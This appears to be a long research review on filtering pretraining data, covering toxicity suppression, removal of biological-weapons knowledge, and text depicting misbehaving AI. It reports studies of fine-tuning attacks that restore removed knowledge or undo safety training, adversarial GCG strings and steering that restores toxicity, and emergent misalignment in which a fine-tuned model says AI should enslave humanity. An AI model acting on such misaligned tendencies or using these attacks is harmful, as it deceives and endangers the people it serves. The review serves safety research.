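Korbak et al. and Prabhumoye et al. come closer to a full comparison, since both trained models on unlabelled, filtered and labelled text. In both studies the unlabelled model was the most toxic. Neither study then detoxified all three models, so neither tested Li et al.'s claim that a model trained on unlabelled toxic text is easier to detoxify later. Li et al. used MEDA and INST as baselines for steering, but did not try steering the labelled models too.

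Anyone with the 4chan mixes could fill most of these gaps by training four more models, one for each combination of posts kept or removed and verdicts included or left out, and giving them all the same post-training. A fifth model, trained with the posts kept and the verdicts shuffled, would show whether any benefit depends on the verdicts being correct or only on the model learning to stop and write one.

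## Keeping toxicity out by targeted suppression and rewriting

A model trained with labels can still write harmful text, because it learned how from the passages marked as bad. *IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) tries to stop models from learning this at all, by finding the words in the corpus that most encourage toxic output and training the model against them. The resulting models are much less toxic than models trained on filtered text, which makes this the strongest recent case for preventing the tendency instead of countering it later. But the training data still contains toxic text, and the paper's own tests contradict its claim that the models have no internal direction for toxicity.

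### Finding the words responsible

An influence function estimates how a model's behaviour would change if one piece of its training text counted slightly more. IF-Guide uses one to give every token in the corpus a score:

S = −gᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss on that token, so a training step on the token moves the parameters along −∇L. The vector g is the direction that makes toxic completions more likely relative to harmless ones, and H is a matrix that corrects for how sharply the loss curves. Leaving H aside, the score measures how far training on the token moves the model towards toxic completions. In a hypothetical model with two parameters and g = (2, −1), a token that moves the parameters by (0.3, 0.1) scores 0.5 and encourages toxicity, while one that moves them by (−0.2, 0.4) scores −0.8 and discourages it.

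Coalson and colleagues first tried a simpler version, which scored whole documents without the comparison to harmless completions. Deleting up to a tenth of the corpus by these scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting half reduced it by 33% but raised perplexity by 21%. Many documents had scored highly because of punctuation and words like "the". The final method works as follows:

1. Take about 20,000 toxic and 64,000 harmless completions from a part of *RealToxicityPrompts* not used for testing, and compute g from them.
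2. Score every token in the corpus.
3. Rank the documents by how many of their tokens are in the top 1% and by the total score of those tokens.
4. Go down the ranking, selecting the top-scoring tokens and one neighbour on each side, until the selection reaches 2% of the corpus.
5. Train a new model from scratch, with the sign of the loss reversed for the selected tokens.

If T is the set of selected tokens, the new loss is

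−Σ log p(x), over tokens not in T, + λ Σ log p(x), over tokens in T

The second sum rewards the model for giving the selected tokens a low probability. The researchers set λ, which controls the strength of this reward, to 1.

Penalizing toxic tokens can suppress toxicity more than deleting the same tokens. In the earlier example, where 3 of every 100 continuations are insults, deleting the 90% that a classifier catches leaves a model that still produces insults about 0.3% of the time. With the penalty, the loss is 0.024 log q − 0.97 log(1 − q), where q is the probability of an insult. This loss keeps falling as q approaches zero, because the penalty for the caught insults outweighs the reward for predicting the missed ones.

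The loss also has no lower limit, which may explain why training broke down when λ was above 1. The resulting models repeated tokens endlessly and had toxicity scores above 0.80.

In a model with 410 million parameters, an ordinary toxicity filter left the toxicity probability at 0.33. Ignoring the tokens that IF-Guide selected during training lowered it to 0.26, and penalising them lowered it to 0.09. So most of the advantage over filtering comes from using the toxic text as a negative example. The penalty is in effect another way of labelling toxic text, so these results don't show that a model should never see abuse.

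The method is also sensitive to how many neighbouring tokens it selects. Selecting none, or two on each side, instead of one on each side brought the toxicity probability back to about 0.44.

### Toxicity and fluency

The main experiments trained models on a billion tokens of OpenWebText, repeated four times. The table gives results for Pythia-1B, an open model design with a billion parameters. RAD, or reward-augmented decoding, uses a second model to favour harmless words as the first one writes. Detoxify scored toxicity, and LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict a passage's last word.

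| Treatment | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.591 | 18.74 | 50.9% |
| Blocklist filter | 0.448 | 18.48 | 49.8% |
| Detoxify filter | 0.357 | 18.58 | 49.1% |
| DPO | 0.433 | 19.14 | 54.4% |
| RAD | 0.138 | not reported | 52.2% |
| IF-Guide | 0.065 | 22.22 | 46.4% |
| IF-Guide and RAD | 0.020 | not reported | 47.4% |

IF-Guide reduced the toxicity probability by a factor of nine as measured by Detoxify, but the size of the reduction depends on the classifier. The researchers had also used Detoxify to choose the toxic examples from which they computed g, and it was trained mostly on explicit abuse. When they rescored the same completions with a classifier for veiled hate, IF-Guide reduced the probability only from 0.563 to 0.230, which was still the best result of any single method.

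Coalson and colleagues understate the drop in fluency, which they consider small. The rise in perplexity is equivalent to a rise of 0.17 in loss, and to a rise of 0.26 for a Llama model of similar size. Both measurements exclude toxic text, so the models got worse at predicting harmless text. The treated Pythia-1B did worse on both fluency tests than an untreated model with 410 million parameters. The researchers suspect that their small corpus caused the drop, which they expect to shrink with more data.

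Applying the same penalty to already pretrained base models worked about as well and did less damage. Up to 800 million tokens of further training cut the toxicity probability by a factor of 3.9 to 10.8 and raised perplexity by at most 6.5%. The largest improvements were in the models with 2.8 and 12 billion parameters, which had ordinary pretraining on the Pile. This counts against the argument that a model must never learn to write toxic text, because these models had learned to write it and largely stopped after the further training.

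### Filtered and unfiltered models after detoxification

An appendix to the paper is directly relevant to Li and colleagues' claim that toxic text makes a model easier to detoxify. Coalson and colleagues pretrained 160-million-parameter models on unfiltered and filtered text, replacing the text the filters removed with clean text, and then detoxified all the models in the same ways. The table gives the models' toxicity probabilities.

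| Pretraining | Base model | After DPO | With RAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0.560 | 0.330 | 0.094 |
| Blocklist filter | 0.390 | 0.228 | 0.056 |
| Detoxify filter | 0.304 | 0.194 | 0.040 |
| IF-Guide | 0.054 | 0.035 | 0.017 |

The models that were less toxic before DPO were also less toxic after it. DPO removed about the same share of toxicity from the unfiltered model (41%) as from the one filtered with Detoxify (36%), so toxic text in pretraining made DPO little more effective. Li and colleagues, by contrast, found that DPO left the 4chan models much less toxic than the clean one. The DPO data may explain the difference, since Li and colleagues used general preference data and this experiment used Lee and colleagues' pairs of toxic and ordinary text.

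This result doesn't fully refute Li and colleagues' theory. OpenWebText has roughly the same share of toxic text as their mix with 5% 4chan posts, but their mix contained more than twenty times as much toxic text in total. A tiny model trained on a billion tokens may never form the distinct representation that the theory requires. No one tried inference-time intervention on these models either. Still, this is a direct comparison of filtered and unfiltered pretraining followed by the same detoxification, and filtering did better.

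### Is there a toxic direction?

Coalson and colleagues write in their introduction that IF-Guide models "inherently lack such toxic directions" and that this makes them less brittle under attack. They examined the internals of Pythia-1B in two ways.

The first was the logit lens, which converts the model's internal state at each layer into word probabilities as if that layer were the last. The test used 426 prompts after which the ordinary model predicts a toxic word. In the ordinary model, the probability of toxic words started to rise around the tenth layer and reached 0.16 by the end. The DPO model followed the same pattern until the last three layers and finished at 0.13. In the IF-Guide model, the probability never exceeded 0.004. So the IF-Guide model does not raise the probability of toxic words in earlier layers and then lower it in later ones, but it could still represent toxicity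 along a direction that doesn't point towards toxic words.

The researchers found such a direction in the second test. They averaged the final-layer activity separately over 5,000 toxic prompts and 5,000 harmless ones, took the difference, and added multiples of it while the models wrote. In the ordinary model, changing the multiple from −5 to +5 raised the toxicity scores from 0.47 to 0.69. In the IF-Guide model, adding the difference had no effect, but subtracting it raised the toxicity probability to 1.0, meaning every prompt drew at least one toxic completion. The researchers conclude that the model suppresses toxicity at least partly through a learned direction, which contradicts their introduction.

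The paper doesn't report how readable the altered model's text was, so a score of 1.0 might mean the model produced strings of swearwords rather than fluent abuse, but the suppression is reversible in either case.

Li and colleagues' theory and IF-Guide's results can therefore both be right. In a hypothetical example, two models represent abuse in a prompt equally clearly along one direction. Each unit along that direction doubles the odds of an insult in the ordinary model and halves them in the IF-Guide model. Only the direction's effect on the output differs, so a developer has to steer the first model away from insults, while the second has in effect learned to avoid them. IF-Guide removes the tendency to write toxic text, which doesn't require removing the representation of toxicity.

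The experiments don't confirm Li and colleagues' theory either, because nobody measured how much this direction overlaps with the directions of other concepts. The loss of fluency would fit their prediction that suppressing a concept damages others entangled with it, but it could also come from penalising harmless words next to toxic ones.

A third method uses a clear toxicity direction during training. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) adds to the usual loss a penalty proportional to the probability of toxicity that a fixed probe assigns to the model's internal activity. It aims to let a model learn the information in unfiltered social media posts without becoming more toxic. The penalty should be more precise if the model separates toxicity more clearly from other concepts. However, the model could also lower the penalty by representing toxicity in a way the probe misses.

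### Attacks and recognition

To test robustness, Coalson and colleagues used GCG to find strings of tokens that would make 410-million-parameter models continue 100 prompts with highly toxic text. The attack succeeded 39% to 43% of the time on the ordinary and DPO models and 22% of the time on the IF-Guide model. The gap between 22% and 39% is about 2.6 standard errors, so it is probably real. Unlike Li and colleagues' attack experiment, this one measures toxic language itself.

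But it doesn't show that lacking a toxic direction protects a model. The researchers' explanation is that an attacker has to shift the output further when toxic words start out so improbable, and that would be true whether or not the model had such a direction.

They also ran a small test of whether a treated model can still recognise toxic text. They took two versions of a model with 2.8 billion parameters, one of them treated with IF-Guide after ordinary pretraining, and fine-tuned both to follow instructions. Each then labelled 100 toxic and 100 harmless texts. The untreated model labelled 87.5% of the toxic texts and 27.0% of the harmless ones correctly, compared with 76.7% and 34.0% for the treated model. The two rates average 57% for the untreated model and 55% for the treated one, where guessing would give 50%. Both models called most texts toxic, so the test is weak evidence that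 recognition survived. It also didn't include a model pretrained with IF-Guide from the start.

That instruction tuning would also have been a good test of durability, but the paper doesn't report how toxic the treated model's writing was afterwards.

### Rewriting hate speech

Other researchers remove the abuse from the text before training on it and try to keep the rest unchanged. Unlike Maini and colleagues, they don't add explanations of the harm. In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this method on DynaHate, the hate speech that Longpre and colleagues used as a detection test.

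A language model with three billion parameters rewrites each text, and a smaller one, fine-tuned on the hate speech, shows which words to avoid. At every step, the method lowers the scores of words to which the smaller model gives a much higher probability than the larger one does. The more their predictions differ, the more words it suppresses and the more strongly it suppresses them. The method produces 18 candidates at different levels of randomness and picks the one with the best combination of low toxicity and similarity to the original.

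The researchers then fine-tuned existing base models on 640 rewritten texts and tested them on prompts from ToxiGen. Each cell shows the results before and after fine-tuning.

| Model | Toxicity probability | Perplexity of output | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.54 → 0.18 | 17.5 → 21.5 | 31.8% → 30.8% |
| Llama 2, 7B | 0.59 → 0.16 | 7.5 → 18.4 | 40.9% → 38.6% |
| OPT, 6.7B | 0.79 → 0.16 | 16.7 → 22.9 | 34.1% → 32.8% |
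| Falcon, 7B | 0.59 → 0.13 | 10.7 → 25.0 | 39.3% → 35.1% |

Toxicity fell by at least two thirds in every model. (The abstract gives GPT2-XL's starting toxicity as 0.42, but that is the score of the best earlier methods.) It also fell on prompts about disability, a subject the researchers had left out of the rewritten texts. The models mostly kept their general knowledge, though Falcon lost four points on MMLU. Writing quality declined more, and the variety of word pairs in the models' output fell by 40% to 51%.

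The rewriting does not always remove the prejudice or preserve the meaning. One rewrite replaces a slur for Jewish people but keeps the claim that they have taken control. Another turns an outburst against foreigners into a statement that foreigners don't bother the writer. Detoxify was used both to help choose the rewrites and to score the trained models, so a model that had learned to express prejudice politely could score well.

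Shao and colleagues fine-tuned models already pretrained on ordinary web text and found that a little training on rewritten hate speech reduces toxic output. They argue that cleaning the pretraining data keeps a model from acquiring toxic knowledge, but they did not pretrain any models to test this. They measured neither toxicity detection nor behaviour after later safety training, so their work doesn't rebut the 4chan result.

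### Rewriting 4chan posts

Jiang, Araújo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Data Refinement*, used the same collection of 4chan posts as Li and colleagues. They took one message and a reply from each of 100,000 randomly chosen discussions and had Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 rewrite the pairs without the toxic content. The mean Perspective score fell from 0.19 to 0.13, slightly below the 0.14 for conversations that Gemini wrote from scratch. These scores are probably averages over several kinds of abuse, because 37% of the board's posts score above 0.5 for toxicity, so the mean for toxicity alone would be at least 0.185 even if all the others scored zero.

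To test whether useful information survived the rewriting, Jiang and colleagues had Gemini extract facts from the original messages and turn them into questions. A smaller Gemini model fine-tuned on the rewritten pairs answered 92% of 5,000 such questions correctly. They report that the same model did worse without the fine-tuning, so some of the knowledge must have come from the rewritten posts. The 92% doesn't measure the share of facts that survived, because the model may have been able to answer many of the questions before fine-tuning, and no model trained on the original posts was tested for comparison.

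The fine-tuned model also picked up the forum's style. Gemini Pro 1.5 failed to recognise its replies as machine-written 31% of the time, up from 4% before fine-tuning. The detoxification experiment scored the toxicity of the data but not of the trained model's output, so it is unknown whether the model picked up any of the forum's abuse. The experiment also didn't test toxicity detection or later safety training, so it doesn't address the 4chan result either.

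The rewritten posts could still help explain that result. They would supply the polite forum text that Li and colleagues' experiment lacked, with much the same subjects and style but less abuse. If models pretrained on the rewritten posts were as easy to detoxify as models pretrained on the originals, little of the benefit would come from toxicity.

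## Filtering dangerous knowledge and text about misbehaving AI

Toxicity filters remove a style of writing. Some developers also want to filter out dangerous knowledge, such as research that could help someone make a biological weapon. Others worry about text that sets a bad example, such as stories in which an AI deceives the people who built it. The findings about toxic text apply only partly to these other kinds of text. A model pretrained without the dangerous research still lacks most of that knowledge after a good deal of later training. Removing text about badly behaved AI also seems to help, but adding text about well-behaved AI helps much more.

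### Removing biology papers

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, trying to keep them from learning about subjects close to biological weapons. They measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge that is related to such weapons but harmless in itself.

A language model extracted technical terms from some 15,000 papers on these subjects, producing a list of 6,178 terms for the filters. The strict filter deleted every document containing two or more of them, which removed 8.4% of the web pages and 9.4% of the documents in a final stage of training on higher-quality text. The mild filter treated the web pages the same way, but in the final stage a classifier checked the documents that the list had caught and restored nearly half of them. All the models trained on the same number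 of tokens, with a little text repeated to make up for what was deleted.

Multiple-choice tests can overstate what a model knows, because the options may give away the answer. Always choosing the longest option gets 46% of WMDP-Bio right, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model scores each option without seeing the others, and the most probable option counts as its answer. The last column of the table averages four tests of general ability.

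| Filter | Multiple choice | Options scored separately | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.0% |
| Mild | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Strict | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |

When the options were scored separately, both filtered models did about as well as guessing. In ordinary multiple choice, they kept half or slightly more of the unfiltered model's lead over chance. Some of the knowledge may have gotten past the filters, or the remaining options may still contain hints.

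Neither filter visibly damaged general ability. The mild filter's apparent gain comes almost entirely from LAMBADA, where the model trained with it scored 54.1%, compared with 47.1% for the unfiltered model. Elsewhere in the paper, what seems to be the same unfiltered model scores 51.9% on LAMBADA, so much of the gain is probably noise.

### How long the ignorance lasts

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes text on a chosen subject. The two worked about equally well at first. When the researchers then fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores on WMDP-Bio didn't change. Ordinary safety training failed in much the same way as circuit breaking when others fine-tuned Llama 2 and SafeLM on harmless data.

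Next, the researchers attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the kind of paper that the filter had removed, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted the attack better than those with circuit breaking, and the researchers estimated that they withstood over ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected by earlier post-training methods. The test was demanding because the attack used the collection of papers from which experts had written the WMDP-Bio questions.

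The attack also needed little computing, about 17 hours on two processors, and the researchers concede that a determined attacker could easily run it for longer. They expect data to be the main obstacle. The WMDP tests and collections of papers cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would be harder to gather.

Filtering can't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. In a test of 1,000 questions about biology papers, filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract that contained the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but none of the defences worked when the models were fine-tuned before the same test. Someone who already has the paper gains less from the model, though. A company that runs its own model could even benefit from this weakness by supplying sensitive papers only to users it trusts.

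The researchers also tried teaching the models false information. They had a language model rewrite the removed papers with wrong facts, then added the results to the last stage of training. This did not clearly improve on filtering and often raised the models' WMDP-Bio scores, perhaps because the papers' vocabulary helped the models guess the answers. Rewritten text did help SafeLM, but that text was meant to explain real harms rather than to misinform.

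### Filtering single words

Deleting whole documents discards harmless text along with the dangerous passages, and misses dangerous passages in documents mostly about something else. To avoid this, Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens in their experiment with medical text. A small classifier used the words on both sides of each token to mark it as medical or not.

They then tried two treatments. One, called loss masking, leaves the medical tokens in the text but doesn't train the model to predict them. The loss becomes

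−Σ log p(x), over tokens not marked as medical

whereas IF-Guide also adds a penalty for predicting the marked tokens. The other treatment, removal, uses the same loss but replaces each medical token with a placeholder. Take the invented sentence "Ann's angina kept her home on Monday". With loss masking, the model reads "angina" when it learns to predict "kept", but never learns to predict "angina" itself. With removal, it never reads the word at all.

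Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest model trained with medical tokens removed predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. Removing whole medical documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the computation. Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams and about as well as the unfiltered model on science subjects outside biology and medicine. Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores.

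The lost knowledge is easier to restore than the factor of 7,000 suggests. When the researchers fine-tuned the largest models on medical papers, restoring the ability lost through removal took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, a method for making a finished model unlearn a subject. Loss masking took three times as many, and document filtering only 1.5 times. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites this study and *Deep Ignorance* as showing that filtering takes "orders of magnitude" more computation to undo, which overstates Rathi and Radford's result for document filtering. They measured how much training a model needed to match an unfiltered one at predicting medical text, while O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their models could answer questions, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

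Filtering also depends on a good classifier. When Rathi and Radford deliberately corrupted some of its labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A stricter threshold can compensate for a poor classifier, but it also removes more harmless text.

A model that knows nothing about a subject may still talk about it. One of the filtered models, for example, described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Developers would therefore want to train such models to refuse. In the earlier result, removal made this easier and document filtering made it harder. Loss masking fell in between. The model trained with it refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model and mistakenly refused few other questions.

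Rathi and Radford's explanation, that the model only has to detect unfamiliar words, would account for this order. After removal, "angina" is completely new to the model. After loss masking, the word has often appeared in the model's input. After document filtering, it has occasionally appeared in the input and the model has also predicted it, in documents about other things. But if the model refuses whatever looks unfamiliar, a developer who had filtered both neurology and infectious disease would find it hard to train the model to refuse questions about only one of them.

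### Why ignorance protects against some harms

Dangerous technical work requires particular facts. Suppose a procedure involves ten choices with five plausible options each, and only one combination works. A random guess has about a one in 10 million (5¹⁰) chance of being right. A model that has never read the answer is in much the same position, and fine-tuning it on cooking or mathematics won't help.

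Writing an insult takes almost no knowledge. There are thousands of possible insults, and most use words that a model has to learn for other purposes. Filtering can make a model less likely to write them, but training on a few examples may be enough to reverse this. No ten examples could teach a model virology, but ten were enough to undo most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training.

O'Brien and colleagues draw a similar distinction between knowledge and propensities, meaning tendencies to respond in a certain way. Li and colleagues, like Maini and colleagues, suggest that a model may have to understand bad behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is true of propensities, such as toxicity or a willingness to help with harmful requests, but not of precise facts found in a small share of documents. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), filtering seems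 to work better against broad fields of knowledge than against narrower behaviours.

O'Brien and colleagues attacked two models from Maini and colleagues, one pretrained on ordinary text and one on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. After fine-tuning on 3,900 harmful requests and answers, versions of the filtered model were on average only slightly more resistant than those of the unfiltered model. When they instead put examples of harmful answers in the prompt, the filtered model was considerably more vulnerable.

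This result fits the hypothesis, but it comes from comparing two small models. The grading also mixes willingness with knowledge, which the hypothesis separates, because GPT-4o scored each answer both on whether the model tried to comply and on how well it succeeded.

The results that O'Brien and colleagues set out to explain are also uncertain. Both the safe-only model's poor performance and the 4chan model's advantage under attack could be due to chance, and Coalson and colleagues' comparison of detoxified models favoured filtering. There is good evidence that filtering protects against dangerous knowledge, but much weaker evidence that it fails to prevent harmful propensities.

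Even filtering out knowledge fails if the model can work out the missing facts from the remaining text, as small models did in Li, Tang and colleagues' artificial medical world. Models may be able to do the same with real technical papers, and O'Brien and colleagues' test of mostly factual questions wouldn't necessarily detect it.

### Examples of good and bad AI behaviour

Text about AI systems could do harm in a third way. When a developer tells a model that it is an AI assistant, the model predicts what such an assistant would do, based partly on the novels, news reports and warnings about dangerous AI it was trained on. If the AI in those texts usually lies or resists being switched off, the model may predict the same behavior for itself. Researchers call this *self-fulfilling misalignment*. A misaligned system pursues aims its developers didn't intend.

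*Alignment Pretraining* tested this with the same model size and amount of ordinary text as O'Brien and colleagues, and used their unfiltered model as its starting point. The filter deleted documents that mentioned AI companies, fictional villains such as HAL 9000 or general AI terms, as well as any that combined a word like "robot" with one like "kills". It removed 9.3% of the web pages. The most common triggers included "machine learning" and "neural networks", so the filter removed a lot of neutral writing about AI along with text about misbehaving AI.

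They also had language models generate roughly 15 million documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision. The documents took many forms, including research papers, news articles and film plots. In some the AI chooses well and in others badly, and each document explains why the AI rejected the alternative. Each model trained on these documents received only those with good choices or only those with bad choices, and they made up about 1% of its training data.

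The test has 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The documents covered the same situations as the 2,671 questions based on articles, but the researchers wrote none for the 1,503 based on textbooks. Guessing would give a misaligned answer 50% of the time.

All the models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers before and after this post-training. The "after" columns are for models prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless.

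| Training data | Articles, before | Textbooks, before | Articles, after | Textbooks, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7 | 39.6 | 33.5 | 31.3 |
| Filtered | 30.9 | 21.7 | 27.7 | 23.1 |
| Unfiltered, bad examples added | 50.8 | 40.1 | 20.9 | 14.5 |
| Unfiltered, good examples added | 9.2 | 5.9 | 9.3 | 7.1 |
| Filtered, good examples added | 4.2 | 4.0 | 7.3 | 5.9 |

On the article questions, filtering lowered the rate by 14 points before post-training and 6 points afterwards. Adding good examples to unfiltered text lowered it by 36 points before post-training and 24 afterwards. The effect was almost as large on the textbook questions, so the models hadn't just memorised the right answers to particular situations.

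The good examples also worked when the researchers added them only at the end of pretraining. In this version, the model trained on a billion extra tokens, half of which were good examples. This reduced the share of misaligned answers on the article questions to 0.9% before post-training and 9.4% after it. A developer could therefore use the method on an existing base model. Average general ability after post-training was two to four points below the unfiltered model's 49%, though some of that drop could be chance, since there was only one run per corpus.

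The improvement also lasted through further training. The models' misalignment rates stayed about the same after fine-tuning on 728 million tokens of programming and multiple-choice questions, whereas SafeLM's rate of harmful answers rose sharply after fine-tuning on a little school mathematics. But the models only had to choose between two written options, which is much easier than behaving well over a long task, and the researchers acknowledge that their test measures inclinations rather than actions.

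The good examples probably have to resemble the test fairly closely. Fiction, including classic novels rewritten to give the characters a kind AI companion, helped much less. The researchers suggest that little of a novel's text is about how the AI behaves, or that models of this size can't apply lessons from everyday situations to dangerous ones.

### Whether a model needs a picture of the wrong action

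*Alignment Pretraining* suggests that the filtered model does worse than the models given good examples because it was trained on very little text about AI in high-stakes situations, and so probably hasn't learned what makes a harmful action harmful. The good examples often describe an AI considering the wrong action and rejecting it. The paper presents this explanation as agreeing with what Li and colleagues and Maini and colleagues say about toxic text.

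Personality tests that the researchers gave the base models provide some support for this. The filtered model's answers were closer to random than the others', which suggests that it had learned little about how an AI is supposed to behave.

In the main results, the filtered model gave fewer misaligned answers than the unfiltered one in all four columns. This fits less well with the idea that a model has to know the wrong action to avoid it, because filtering should then have made the models worse. The filtered model also did much better than guessing, so it must have had some basis for choosing the better action.

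Filtering may have helped less than these results suggest, though, because the unfiltered model had the strongest tendency to choose an option by its position. The researchers asked each question with the options in both orders, so this tendency pulls a model's average towards 50%. If a model chose by position on half the questions and picked the misaligned action on 30% of the rest, its overall rate would be 40%.

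Filtering didn't reduce the benefit of the good examples either. With them, the filtered model had lower rates than the unfiltered one in every column, though after post-training the difference was only one or two points. The good examples therefore seem to work without ordinary writing about bad AI. But a model could still learn about the wrong action from the good examples, since many of them describe it. The researchers didn't try documents in which the AI behaves well and never considers the alternative, which could show whether those descriptions are needed.

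A simpler explanation is that the model learns what an AI usually does. Suppose a corpus contains 60 stories in which an AI behaves badly and 40 in which it behaves well. Filtering out 90% of each leaves 6 and 4, so the share of bad stories is still 60%. Adding 900 good stories to the original corpus reduces that share to 6%. The real filter mainly targeted negative portrayals, which might be why it lowered the rate of misbehavior at all. If this explanation is right, good examples work because they outnumber the bad ones, and they don't need to describe the wrong action.

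The model trained on added examples of bad behaviour provides the best evidence for Li and colleagues' theory. It was the most misaligned model in the table before post-training, but afterwards it gave fewer misaligned answers than either the unfiltered or the filtered model. The researchers suggest that training on text about bad behaviour early may have made that behaviour easier to target in post-training, as Li and colleagues propose for toxicity.

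However, the result reversed when the researchers added the bad examples only in the last 9% of pretraining or only in the extra billion tokens at the end. After post-training, those models had misalignment rates of 42.3% and 42.6% on the article questions, well above the unfiltered model's 33.5%. They also read about a tenth as many bad examples, so either the timing or the amount could explain the difference. The researchers have no clear explanation for several of these patterns, and they could afford only one pretraining run for each corpus. Even the successful version, at 20.9%, had more than twice the misalignment rate of the model given good examples.

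### What removal did for each kind of text

Harmful style, harmful knowledge and harmful examples call for different tests, because a model needs something different from the text in each case.

| Text removed | What the model needs for the harm | Effect of removing it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic language | A manner of writing, mostly in ordinary words | The strictest web filter halved toxic output and slightly weakened toxicity detection | Studies disagree on whether it makes later detoxification harder |
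| Dangerous facts | Specific information that is hard to guess | Models kept 50% to 58% of their lead over chance in multiple choice and little or none when the options were scored separately, and the effect outlasted much more fine-tuning than post-training methods did | The model can still use facts supplied in the prompt |
| Depictions of bad AI conduct | An expectation about how an AI behaves | Misaligned answers fell from 45% to 31% before post-training, and from 34% to 28% after it | Adding good examples did much more, reaching 9% both before and after |

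## Whether knowing toxicity well helps a model avoid it

Filtering can't keep a model from learning how to write insults, and Li and colleagues argue that learning more about toxic language helps, because a model that knows toxicity well is easier to steer away from it. But a model can recognize toxic text and still produce it, and research on how models turn malicious suggests that the same knowledge can also make models behave worse.

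### The argument in four premises

Li and colleagues don't set out their argument formally, but it comes to this:

1. A model that reads more toxic text in pretraining gets better at recognising toxicity.
2. Better recognition comes with a more distinct internal handle on toxicity, meaning a direction that overlaps little with the directions for other concepts.
3. Developers can use that handle to suppress toxic output at little cost to the model's other abilities.
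4. The suppression holds when people use the model, attack it or train it further.

A model trained on filtered text also recognises a good deal of abuse, so each premise compares two models. To show that exposure improves recognition, researchers have to vary the toxic text in pretraining and keep everything else as similar as possible. Two groups have come fairly close to this, and both found an improvement, so the premise that exposure improves recognition is the best supported.

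Researchers need to measure the angles between directions to show that a model's direction for toxicity is more distinct, because a probe can be accurate even when concepts overlap heavily. Li and colleagues measured those angles only in their toy network. To show that toxicity is easier to suppress, researchers have to compare models at an equal loss of general ability. In that comparison, the advantage of the 4chan models varied a lot with the method and the test. Testing whether detoxification lasts requires attacking the detoxified models and training them further. The only evidence on this is one attack experiment, and its result could be due to chance.

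The premise about a distinct handle has the least direct support, but the argument doesn't require it, because developers could still benefit if toxic text made models easier to detoxify for some other reason. They do need the detoxification to last, so the argument is most vulnerable on durability.

### A handle turns both ways

The main objection is that anything a developer can use to suppress toxicity, someone else can use to increase it. Reversing the sign of the shift in activation steering makes the output more toxic. If the toxicity direction overlaps little with other concepts, that also helps an attacker, who can make the model abusive without making it incoherent. Even the model that Coalson and colleagues described as lacking a toxic direction had one, and steering along it brought the toxicity back.

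A model's ability to recognise toxic text can also be used to either reduce or increase toxicity. Suppose a model drafts 1,000 replies, of which 100 are toxic, and it recognises 90% of the toxic ones while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. It flags 90 toxic drafts and 45 harmless ones. A developer who discards the flagged drafts is left with 10 toxic replies among 865, or 1.2%. A user who keeps only the flagged drafts gets 90 toxic replies among 135, or 67%. If nobody acts on the flags, the share stays at 10%, however accurate they are.

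Li and colleagues could reply that attackers already have many ways to make a model abusive, while developers lack clean ways to prevent it, so a better way to control toxicity helps developers more. That may be true of models a company keeps on its own servers, but it is less convincing for open models. Either kind can also become malicious without anyone intending it.

### Emergent misalignment

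In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer coding requests with insecure code. According to Nature Asia's Japanese-language summary, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, saying for example that AI should enslave humanity, while the original model gave none. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

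Whether fine-tuning on insecure code makes a model misaligned depends on what the training examples imply about the code's purpose. *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which first reported the effect, includes an experiment with altered requests, in which the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model fine-tuned on these examples did not become misaligned. This suggests that the original examples teach a model about the kind of character who would give insecure code to an unsuspecting user.

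### The toxic persona

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found an internal feature that fits this explanation. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal state down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Theirs had 2.1 million features, each with its own direction. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, which also made it broadly misaligned. They then picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most and steered the original model along each one's direction.

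The feature with the strongest effect, which the researchers call the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters in web text. It was also active on prompts that tell a chatbot to play a character without rules. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other strong features were related to sarcasm.

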